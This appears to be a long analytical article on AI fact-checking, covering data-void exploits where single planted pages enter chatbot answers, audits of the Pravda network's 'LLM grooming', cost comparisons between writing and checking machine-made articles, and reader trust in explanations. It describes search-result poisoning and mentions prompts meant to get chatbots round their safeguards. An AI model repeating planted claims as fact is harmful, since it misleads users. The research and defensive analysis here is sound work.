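Counting origins doesn't help when only one page covers the subject. Researchers call a subject a data void when people search for it but reliable sources have published little or nothing about it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2017, after the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas. False posts blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official information did, and searches for the town's name returned them.

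Early experiments on this problem used document collections that the researchers controlled. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), Pan and colleagues had a language model write false articles and added them to the collections that question-answering programs searched. The programs' answers became much less accurate. Those programs are now old, and a closed collection is easier to contaminate than the web, where a false page has to compete with other pages for a place in the search results.

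Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless subjects in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page about each on the live web. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. Their page on the subject turned up in 156 of the answers (31%). It never turned up for 15 of the subjects, and for the other 41 the rate was 42%.

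These figures include seven answers that only listed the page as a source. Of the 149 answers that used its content, 40 included a warning, such as a remark that the information was unconfirmed. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated the invented content without a warning.

Users could do little to keep the page out of their answers. It appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones, differences small enough to be chance. The choice of system made no clear difference either. The systems did flag the content more often when questions were sceptical, in 18 of 44 answers compared with 8 of 50 for neutral questions.

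The experiment had no comparison group of well-covered subjects, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the gap in coverage. The systems were also general chatbots that nobody had instructed to check anything. Still, a single page was often enough to produce the effect. Whether a person or a machine wrote that page makes little difference to the checker, but language models make such pages easy enough to produce for very obscure subjects.

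### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known real case of copied sources is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. By one estimate the network published 3.6 million articles that year, yet hardly anybody reads them, and one of its English-language sites has only about 955 visitors a month. Some researchers therefore suspect that the network is meant to get its stories into language models' training data and search results, which they call "LLM grooming".

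Two audits in spring 2025 measured how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, reported 33% in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. The table combines figures from both audits with details from the full NewsGuard report, which the AI Incident Database (2025) republished.

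| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims, each in three prompt styles | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Only one of NewsGuard's three prompt styles was a neutral question. Another assumed the claim was true, and the third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. If NewsGuard's chatbots had repeated false claims in only 5% of their answers to neutral questions, the other two styles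 would have needed to average about 48% to produce the overall figure. That seems plausible, although the published report has no figures by style.

The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They ran their test on 22 April, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, and took five of their 13 questions from it. By then, news coverage of the report could have helped the chatbots reject those claims. In November, UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of those claims and linked to fact-checkers.

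The audits' results differ much less on how often chatbots link to the network. Excluding two chatbots that never cite sources, NewsGuard's rate is 16%, about twice the Harvard study's 8%. In the Harvard study, nearly all the links came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim. A third of the others presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which misleads readers even though the answers don't endorse the claim.

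NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, since AI companies are potential customers for its ratings. Alyukov and colleagues declare no competing interests and published all their questions. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts. NewsGuard's count may still be right, but the missing prompts make it harder to check. The Harvard study also has a weakness. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time they got the same question, so the answers contain less information than 416 independent answers would.

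The lower figure is more relevant to fact-checking, because people who use a checker ask whether a claim is true. The higher figure applies when people ask loaded questions or want a falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids. Fourteen of the 34 links came from NewsGuard's narrow claims and 20 from questions that matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. The broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, seem to have produced none. If the network had corrupted the models in training, it should have affected their answers to the broad questions too.

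This is a good argument against corrupted training, but a weaker one against manipulation. The researchers reason that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them, and Guerra and colleagues' results suggest that one page can be enough. Missing coverage and deliberate flooding can both contribute to the same wrong answer.

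### What the 2026 audits found

Two later audits looked for problems on subjects with little coverage. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that compiles lists of disinformation sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Russian state-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

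"Repeated" here includes answers that attributed the claim to its source and cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral gave eight answers, ranging from finding no evidence to stating flatly that Russia controlled the village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, adding that it had found only Russian state media reports quoting the ministry and no independent confirmation. GDI counts Claude's answer among the 70%, yet it is close to what a good fact-checker would write.

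The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. As InternetUA reported in *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

The audits' headline figures range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because the audits chose different subjects and counted different things. The 5% figure comes from testing a mix of well-known and obscure claims and counting only outright agreement. The figure of about 70% comes from testing subjects selected for their lack of coverage and counting any repetition.

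Good results on familiar propaganda may also be a poor guide to how models handle new claims. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian test of 60 models on 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's newest model was in the bottom third. A Claude model did the grading, which could have favoured other Claude models, though disinformation experts validated the grading. Claude also did better than Mistral in GDI's results, but it still presented a contested claim as true in about a fifth of its answers.

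### Evidence that was once right

An honest source can mislead a checker if it is out of date. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) looked for this problem in three benchmarks. They had three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 120B) judge each claim using new Google results, arranged by date. Whenever all three models agreed on a verdict that differed from the benchmark's label, the researchers compared the old evidence with the new.

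In one study, researchers concluded that the evidence supplied with three fact-checking benchmarks was outdated or incomplete for 57 of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC, 73 of the 733 in CoverBench, and 245 of the 5,000 in FACTors. Three annotators reviewed 100 of these cases and largely preferred the newer evidence.

The claim that ivermectin treats coronavirus is a convincing example. AVeriTeC labels it as conflicting evidence, which was reasonable in 2020, when a laboratory study looked promising and nobody had finished the large trials. Trials in 2021 and 2022 found no meaningful benefit, and with these results all three models called the claim false.

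Another of their examples is doubtful. AVeriTeC labels as supported the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks do not stop the public from catching the coronavirus. The newer evidence describes early statements that discouraged people from wearing masks and a later reversal of that advice. The models then labelled the claim false. The newer evidence was better, but the models' verdict was wrong because the claim is about what the Surgeon General said before the advice changed.

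Newer evidence can also be worse. One CoverBench claim is that net interest expense rose by 1.0% from 2017 to 2018. The benchmark's evidence, a cruise company's accounts, supports the claim by showing a rise from $267.8 million to $270.4 million. The claim doesn't name the company, so the web search returned figures for US government spending and a university's revenue instead.

With the benchmark's own evidence, the researchers' system got 78% of the AVeriTeC claims right, and 88% after they removed the 57 disputed claims. Deleting 57 wrong answers and changing nothing else would also produce this rise, since 390 correct answers out of 500 is 78% and 390 out of 443 is 88%. The same arithmetic reproduces the gains on the other two benchmarks. Replacing the old evidence with new, dated evidence then raised accuracy on AVeriTeC only from 88.0% to 89.4%, or about six claims, and on the other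 two benchmarks by 1.9 and 0.5 points.

These improvements are small, but the benchmark labels are as old as the claims, so they are a poor test of up-to-date evidence. The study is more useful as a warning that perhaps one in ten claims in these benchmarks has a questionable label.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a list of bad sites. GDI tested one with 191 entries on Claude, using 34 matched pairs of answers. The search results included a listed site in 30 cases without the list and in one case with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 and 13). The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, but the list did not solve the problem. GDI has an interest in such lists working, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

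A blocklist can fail because the same story is available elsewhere. NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains, and that blocking all of them would still leave the state media and commentators it copies from. Respectable sites can also carry the material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Pravda articles cited as sources on Wikipedia, and a sensible blocklist would not include Wikipedia. Developers can also apply a blocklist to training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model trained without the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. Filtering the training data protects what the model learns from it, but does not stop the model from finding the same material in a later search.

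Companies also have to use the existing lists. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

A list of outlets known to be unreliable does little harm to honest small outlets, as long as it is accurate, but a list of approved outlets does them much more. Restricting a checker to mainstream news can improve its accuracy on very recent claims, but many local events appear in only one newspaper. If that newspaper is not on the approved list, the checker can no longer confirm a council vote that the newspaper covered. It also can't conclude anything from finding no coverage, because no approved outlet would have reported the vote anyway.

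Fake local outlets make sources harder to rate. About 40 of the Pravda sites are named after Ukrainian cities and regions, such as News-Kiev.ru. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard found chatbots citing fake local news sites as reliable sources. Because a fake local newspaper can look much like a real one, a rating has to depend on the outlet's record and staff, and someone has to fund that research for thousands of small papers.

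Eldifrawi and colleagues' rule of preferring primary sources seems fairer, because it gives a small town's minutes as much weight as a ministry's. In their tests, though, removing the search for primary sources did not significantly change accuracy. A primary source can also be a party to the dispute. In one of their examples, Donald Trump claimed in 2025 that the Biden administration had spent millions on "making mice transgender". News outlets rated the claim false, but the researchers prefer the spending records on the White House website, which seemed to support it. Trump's own administration ran that website by then, so its presentation of the records was not independent of him.

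Date limits work well for testing because they keep out later fact-checks and events. In everyday use, a limit set at the date of the claim would also exclude later corrections, such as the ivermectin trials. Preferring the newest pages instead favours whoever publishes first about a breaking story. A checker could avoid both problems by giving two verdicts, one for the date of the claim and one for today. It would still need reliable publication dates, and dropping pages that lack them may exclude small sites most often.

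Tests of independence would correct the library example, but a rule that every claim needs two separate origins would reject any true story that only one reporter covered. It is better to weight a single origin by its reliability. If a careful local newspaper is 20 times as likely to report a vote that happened as one that didn't, its report alone raises the probability that the vote happened from 50% to 95%. If an anonymous page is only twice as likely, its report raises the probability from 50% to 67%.

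That still requires the checker to identify which kind of page it has found, and it often can't when the site is new and the subject obscure. Guerra and colleagues doubt that filters can separate planted pages from niche or minority views without human judgement, and suggest that systems flag claims with little support and keep the sources visible. Claude's answer about Volnoye did this. The same wording would suit a true story reported only by a small newspaper. The story would stay in the answer, with a note that the newspaper was the only source. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass warnings about data voids to chatbots and work with news organisations to fill the voids. Filling them would help the most, but it means paying reporters to cover subjects that few people read about.

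## Machine-written falsehoods: how common they are and what they cost to check

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, according to its annual review for 2025.

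The share is lower across Europe. *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), covers 1,605 fact-checks that 38 organisations in its network published in December 2025. Of these, 252 (16%) were about content created or altered with AI, a record at the time. In EDMO's July 2026 report the share was 15% (210 of 1,361), after a dip in May. EDMO thought the latest increase was probably due to a fashion for AI-generated "fan cams" during the men's football World Cup, so these figures can move a lot for reasons that have little to do with politics or health.

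### What 112 British cases contained

Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. According to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, people saw them tens of millions of times. The researchers judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate.

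They then assessed each item with a model of harm from an earlier four-year project. They found a substantive potential for harm in 46 items (41%) and little or none in the other 66. The possible harms fell into eight fields, including social unrest, financial loss from scams, damage to health, and abuse serious enough to affect how the victim behaves. Of the 58 possible outcomes, 39 could have affected a large part of society and only one concerned a specific individual.

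These are judgements about what the content could do, and the researchers did not measure its actual effects. They describe the 112 cases as a snapshot of examples, so the 41% is not an estimate for AI-generated misinformation in general.

Text seems to be a minority of this material. The sample consisted of videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false chatbot statements, and only the chatbot statements are clearly text. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* gives a rough breakdown of a larger collection of 1,229 fact-checked claims that involved AI. AI images (422), AI videos (322) and deepfake videos (136) account for 72% of them. But ImageWhisperer is a tool for checking images, so its collection may well contain more pictures than a newsroom would see.

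People can also be deceived without AI. Media@LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes 402 pieces of visual misinformation from four countries. In Belgium, France and the UK, pictures that people had cropped, edited or mislabelled without AI were more common than AI-generated ones. AI content was the majority only in the United States. Full Fact also warned in a 2026 report that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

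### What fact-checkers choose to check

All of these shares describe what fact-checkers chose to check, which can differ greatly from what is circulating. Suppose that 6% of false content online involves AI, and that fact-checkers are five times as likely to pick an AI item as any other, because AI fakes are striking and readers ask about them. AI items would then make up 24% of their checks. The rise from four checks to 27 could likewise reflect more AI content, better recognition of it, or more interest from editors. All three probably contributed, but the records don't show how much each did.

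For text, the bias may be in the opposite direction. A fact-checker who notices a hand with six fingers will record that the picture came from AI, but one who refutes a false post about taxes has no particular reason to ask whether a person or a model wrote it. Machine-written text could therefore be common among the posts fact-checkers review without appearing in their counts.

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, ran two detectors of machine-written text over MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts matched to claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as machine-written only if one detector classified it that way with complete certainty and the other did not completely rule it out. By this test, the share was 0.93% for posts from 2021 (before ChatGPT existed), 1.85% for 2023, and 2.15% for the first months of 2024,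 when their data ends.

The researchers were highly confident that models had written or edited at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts, because at least 93% of the texts the detectors flagged on benchmarks were machine-written. But this precision depends on how common machine-written text is, and such text made up between half and nine tenths of the benchmarks. When people write almost all the posts, false alarms make up a much larger share of what a detector flags.

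On the researchers' own benchmark of social media posts, the detectors flagged 1.08% of human posts and 49.9% of machine-written ones. At those rates, in a sample of 10,000 posts that included 158 machine-written ones, the detectors would flag 79 posts correctly and 106 wrongly. The total of 185 is 1.85% of the sample, the same share that the researchers found for 2023, but fewer than half of the flags would be right.

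The estimate still roughly holds because the detectors also miss about half of the machine-written posts, which offsets most of the false alarms. The example implies that about 1.6% of these posts are machine-written. Treating every flag from 2021 as a false alarm gives about 1.9% for 2023 and 2.5% for early 2024. The researchers' other method, which uses the detectors' average scores, gives between 1.5% and 15% for 2023. The share was therefore probably small but rising in early 2024, and it may be much higher now.

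Machine authorship was a poor sign of falsehood in these collections, too. The detectors flagged 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure represents only six posts. In a set of news articles about US elections, they flagged only slightly more of the fake articles (3.27%) than of the real ones (2.61%). The differences between languages were larger, with 4.7% of Polish posts and 4.2% of French ones flagged.

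Macko and colleagues point out that fact-checkers can examine only a small sample of the most viral or suspicious claims. An obscure machine-written article that nobody complained about is therefore missing from both MultiClaim and Full Fact's records.

### A test on invented news stories

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) test how well a model can check stories of this kind. They had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, write 92 news stories that each contained something false. Some were impossible, such as one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who died in 2020, rejoining the Lakers. Some were very unlikely, such as one about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. Others described a real event but changed its date, place or participants.

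When asked about whole stories, GPT-4o correctly judged 36 of its own 47 to be false, got nine wrong and gave no verdict on two. Every story contained an error, so a program that called everything false would have got all 47 right. The researchers included no true stories, which such a program would have got wrong.

They learned more by splitting the stories by hand into 1,337 claims, some true and some false. The table shows how GPT-4o judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with Google search results.

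| GPT-4o's verdict | 165 true claims, no search | 165 true claims, search | 532 false claims, no search | 532 false claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 (87%) | 112 (68%) | 206 (39%) | 381 (72%) |
| Wrong | 4 (2%) | 24 (15%) | 29 (5%) | 68 (13%) |
| None | 18 (11%) | 29 (18%) | 297 (56%) | 83 (16%) |

Overall, search cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16% but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. It helped on false claims and hurt on true ones, because GPT-4o could already judge most true claims correctly without it, and the search results introduced errors. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

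Search added 144 right verdicts and 59 wrong ones. If withholding a verdict does no harm, search is an improvement as long as a wrong verdict does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The search returned nothing for 114 claims, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. It was right on 64 of those (86%), slightly more often than when it had search results (84%). Yao and colleagues suggest that an empty list of results in the prompt may have led the model to guess that the claim was false. Since 76% of the claims in this test were false, that guess would usually have been right, but it would be wrong about true stories from places with little news coverage.

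Without search, GPT-4o failed on 80% of the claims in its local news stories, such as one about an invented free rave in a park in Watertown, Massachusetts, compared with 39% of those in its national stories. These figures count a missing verdict as a failure, and 315 of the 353 failures were missing verdicts. "I can't tell" is a reasonable answer about an invented local event when the model can't search, so the 80% mostly reflects a lack of information rather than wrong verdicts.

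Both models also did better on claims about lasting facts, such as "Aryna Sabalenka is Belarusian," than on claims about events, such as where and when somebody played a match. Yao and colleagues think lasting facts and national stories are easier because they appear more often in training data.

Both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones. The nearest follow-up is a trial by Full Fact (2026), which asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. This suggests that the problem has persisted since GPT-4o, though the trial doesn't give an error rate. A newer model will have been trained on more information about 2024 tennis, but not on an event that somebody has just invented. Bad search results can also still cause it to make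 errors, as they did with Claude Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC.

### One wrong date in a fluent report

Sabalenka beat Zheng Qinwen in the final of the 2024 Australian Open at Rod Laver Arena on 27 January. One of the test stories had the date as 20 January and read just as well. A language model writes by choosing likely words, and both dates are likely in a tennis report. Fluency depends on whether a sentence resembles other sentences, not directly on whether the event happened.

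Bylines and cited institutions are not much better as a guide to an article's accuracy. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how authoritative thousands of machine-written articles looked, based on their bylines and the institutions they cited. Another model then used the web to check the articles. Those that looked more authoritative named more real people and organisations, but their claims were hardly more likely to be supported.

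A report with one altered fact is especially hard to catch. A search for the Sabalenka story returns genuine reports that agree with it about the players, the score and the stadium. A checker that tests whether the sources broadly match the story will find that they do. To find the error, it has to test each claim separately, and its own mistakes add up across those tests.

The test stories typically contained between 10 and 20 checkable claims, so suppose a report contains 15 and only one is false. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o with search would catch the false claim 72% of the time, but it would also wrongly reject about two of the 14 true ones. Only about one in four of its objections would point to the real error, so an editor who looked into them would soon stop trusting it. Without search, about half of its objections would be right, but it would miss the error 61% of the time.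 A better model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but most of its objections would be right only if it rejected far fewer than 7% of true claims.

Half of the articles in VEX-Bench were true reports that a model had rewritten to mislead. The checking model found support for about 96% of the claims in the originals and 25% to 83% of those in the rewritten versions, depending on the prompts. At 83%, a misleading article has about two more unsupported claims in every 15 than an honest one, and even honest articles contain a few claims that a search can't confirm. Huang and colleagues conclude that detecting the stealthiest rewrites requires comparing them with the original report, which again means finding out what a text was based on, as human fact-checkers do.

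### What it costs to write and to check an article

VEX-Bench, a September 2026 study, measured the cost of writing and checking machine-generated articles. Seven models wrote 5,880 articles on 60 subjects, covering health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them using web searches. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check.

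| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Average of all seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio depends mainly on the price of the model that wrote the article. Between the first and third rows, the cost of writing differs by a factor of more than 30 and the cost of checking by a factor of 1.4. Grok 4.1 Fast's ratio of 169 therefore comes mainly from its low price, and is weak evidence of how hard its articles are to check.

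Web searches made up about two thirds of the cost of checking. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, the rate of one commercial provider, which implies that the average article took between four and five searches. They estimated the rest of the cost from the length of the checking model's transcripts. A developer with access to cheaper searches could cut the total considerably.

The average writing costs include only usable articles, not failed attempts. When the researchers simply asked for an invented article, the models complied only about a third of the time. Refusals therefore raise the cost of writing somewhat above 1.45 cents, though the models rarely refused some of the study's prompts.

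The 17.86-cent cost of checking doesn't cover everything needed to verify an article. Huang and colleagues treat the checker's results as signals, not established truth, so its verdicts may be wrong. The checker could also search only public web pages, and some claims need an expert or private records. If a human fact-checker spent three hours on such an article at $30 an hour, the check would cost $90, about 6,200 times as much as writing the article.

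Invented articles often paired real institutions with invented people, for example by attributing the central claim to a nonexistent official at the Federal Reserve. A quick check confirms that the institution is real, which makes the rest of the article seem more credible than it is. The official is harder to check, because finding no trace of a person doesn't always mean they were invented. It is meaningful evidence for a senior central bank official, but very weak evidence for a nurse at a small clinic. Most of the invented names were unique, but each model also reused a few, so an "expert" who comments on several unrelated subjects is a useful warning sign.

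### The argument that checking must lose

Writing a falsehood costs less than checking one, and the writer decides how many there will be, so it seems that a determined liar can always exhaust a checker's budget. At the average costs in VEX-Bench, 10,000 articles a day would cost $145 to write and $1,786 to check, or about $53,000 and $652,000 over a year.

Huang and colleagues add that such articles can crowd out other work. Many of the articles cite official bodies and describe serious harms, features that make an editor decide that something needs checking. This is plausible, but it rests on a language model's ratings of the articles, which the researchers had aligned with the ratings of two people. Nobody observed a newsroom choosing between these articles and others.

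Which side wins depends on their budgets as well as the ratio, and those budgets are rarely equal. A large social network could easily afford $652,000 a year, while a local newspaper could not afford a tenth of that. The argument also assumes that every article makes a new claim, that every article needs a check, and that costs stay the same. These assumptions are often false, though each holds in some important cases.

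### When one check serves many copies

Many false articles repeat the same claim. Claim matching means recognising that a new text makes a claim somebody has already checked, and reusing the verdict. A typical system searches a database of checked claims, using the same kinds of search that find evidence, and a model or an editor then decides whether the closest claim matches the one in the new text. Many of the overnight checks by Caulfield's agent relied on older debunks.

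If matching were free, one check at the average cost would pay for itself after about 13 copies, in the sense that the copies would have cost more to write than the check cost to make. Matching is not quite free. If it costs *m* cents per copy, the number of copies needed is

17.86 ÷ (1.45 − *m*)

| Cost of matching one copy | Copies needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| 0.5 cents | 19 |
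| 1 cent | 40 |
| 1.45 cents or more | Never |

Comparing lists of numbers costs almost nothing, but a careful match needs a model to read both texts. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million input tokens, reading 500 tokens costs 0.15 cents, which barely changes the result for an average article. But Grok 4.1 Fast can write another version of an article for only 0.13 cents, so a checker spending 0.15 cents on each match would never break even, though it would after 169 copies if matching were free. The checker would need a cheaper model for matching.

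The calculation assumes that each copy is a fresh rewrite. Verbatim reposts cost nothing to make, so by this measure the checker could never break even on them, but they add little to the checker's costs because a program can recognise identical text for almost nothing.

Claim matching works well against operations like the Pravda network, which mostly republishes existing material. Checking each of the 3.6 million articles that the network reportedly published in 2024 separately would cost about $640,000. If each story appeared 20 times on average, checking each story once would cost about $32,000, and matching all the articles at 0.15 cents each would add about $5,400.

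Claim matching fails when the claims differ and only the wording is the same. A model can write 500 articles, each saying that a different town's council has voted to close its library. Each claim needs its own check, because the vote may have happened in one or two of the towns. The articles look almost identical, so an imprecise matching system would apply the verdict for one town to all the others. A liar who knows about claim matching has good reason to write this way, since it takes no more work than rewriting a single claim 500 times.

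Matching also repeats any mistake in the original check. If 13% of verdicts are wrong, as in the test of GPT-4o with search, reusing them doesn't change the error rate but attaches some of the wrong verdicts to thousands of posts. It is therefore worth spending much more than 18 cents on a check that will be used for many copies, and having a person review it. Stored verdicts also need dates, since a false claim can later come true.

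An earlier fact-check helps only if it is used. In some cases, the chatbots in Full Fact's trial had access to a published correction and still gave misinformation.

### When few articles find readers

Most false articles probably do little harm because hardly anyone reads them. The Pravda network's sites, for example, have few visitors. People saw Full Fact's 112 cases tens of millions of times, yet more than half of those cases had little or no potential for harm. A checker can ignore an article until people start to share it.

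Checking only the articles that find an audience can cost less than writing all of them. If checking an article costs 12.4 times as much as writing one, the total cost of checking is lower when fewer than about 8% of the articles need a check. For example, if 100 of 10,000 articles find an audience, writing all 10,000 costs $145 and checking the 100 costs about $18. For the cheapest model, the threshold is about 0.6%, or 60 of the 10,000.

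Waiting to check a story until it has an audience fails when the harm comes quickly. After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false stories about the attack spread online and riots followed. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that AI had helped to drive some of the fake news, primarily for financial gain, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* reports that 2,089 artificially generated sites around the world look like news pages, and that some earn money from advertising with little or no human oversight. Such sites earn more when more people open their articles, so their operators want stories that spread fast, and many people will have read one before it is popular enough to attract a check.

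Checking only popular claims also misses falsehoods that need few readers to do harm. A scam can ruin one person, and a false accusation can hurt a shopkeeper even if it spreads no further than one street. Neither would rank as popular in a system that monitors a whole country.

Chatbots may also read false pages. In the test with invented subjects, a single page that hardly anyone had reason to visit was often enough to get its content into chatbots' answers, and its visitor numbers would have given no warning. In that situation, it makes sense to check when somebody asks the question, and the cost then depends on how many people ask, not on how many false pages exist.

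### When prices fall

Language models keep getting cheaper, which should lower the cost of checking an article. It also lowers the cost of writing one, and the checker pays for searches as well. The table applies hypothetical price cuts to the averages from VEX-Bench.

| Change in prices | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |
| Models ten times cheaper | 0.145 | 12.10 | 83 |
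| Searches ten times cheaper | 1.45 | 7.55 | 5 |
| Both ten times cheaper | 0.145 | 1.79 | 12 |

If models became cheaper but search did not, each check would cost less, yet the ratio of checking cost to generation cost would get much worse. Cheaper search helps only the checker. A company that runs its own search engine, such as Google, is therefore in a much better position than a charity that buys results at 2.5 cents each.

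For most purposes, the absolute cost of a check matters more than its ratio to the cost of writing the post. If a check costs 2 cents, a platform can afford to check every post that more than a few hundred people see, however little the post cost to write. Models can write a practically unlimited number of posts, but people can read only so many in a day, so a checker does better to budget for the posts people read than for all the posts models write.

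Lower prices don't help with claims that software can't settle. If the only way to find out whether a council voted to close its library is to telephone the clerk, a journalist has to call and wait for an answer, and journalists' time is not getting cheaper. Invented local stories often make claims like this. They cost a fraction of a cent to write, no earlier fact-check will match them, and the few people who read them may be the only ones affected.

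## Experiments on readers: what evidence and explanations do to trust

A checker has no effect until someone reads its verdict and decides whether to accept it. Researchers have studied that decision mostly through online experiments, in which people judge claims or headlines with help from a language model that is sometimes wrong. Explanations misled readers in several of these experiments and did no measurable harm in another.

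### Persuasive, grounded and faithful explanations

Suppose someone claims that lorries can no longer use a town's old bridge. This is true because the council banned them last month, but a checker returns "refuted". It could explain the wrong verdict in any of these ways.

| Explanation | Wording | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | "This is false. Engineers inspect the bridge regularly, and officials have confirmed that it is safe for vehicles of every size." | Very little, because it cites nothing |
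| Grounded | "This is false. The council's page about the bridge, dated May 2022, lists no restrictions." | The page is old, so a ban could be newer |
| Faithful | "The model answered 'refuted' because the claim resembles false rumours about road closures. It would have given the same answer without the council's page." | The verdict does not depend on the evidence |

One explanation can have several of these properties, but none of them guarantees that the verdict is right. The grounded explanation may also be persuasive, and it would be faithful too if the council's page had determined the verdict.

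Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them do what they are trying to do). Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. Readers cannot detect this mismatch from the text, so researchers have to test for it, for example by deleting the evidence.

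Most experiments on readers use "explanation" loosely. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached that answer. The results below therefore mainly concern persuasive and grounded explanations.

### Trust and reliance

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person does with its output. They write that people with too little trust in a system reject output that would have helped them, while those with too much accept its mistakes.

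The goal should therefore be for readers to accept verdicts more readily when the verdicts are right, not simply to trust the checker more. Suppose a checker gets 70 of 100 claims right. One reader accepts 65 of the right verdicts and 5 of the wrong ones. Another accepts 49 of the right verdicts and 21 of the wrong ones, as expected from accepting 70% at random. Both accept 70 verdicts and might report the same level of trust in a questionnaire. But counting both right verdicts rejected and wrong verdicts accepted, the first reader makes 10 mistakes and the second makes 42.

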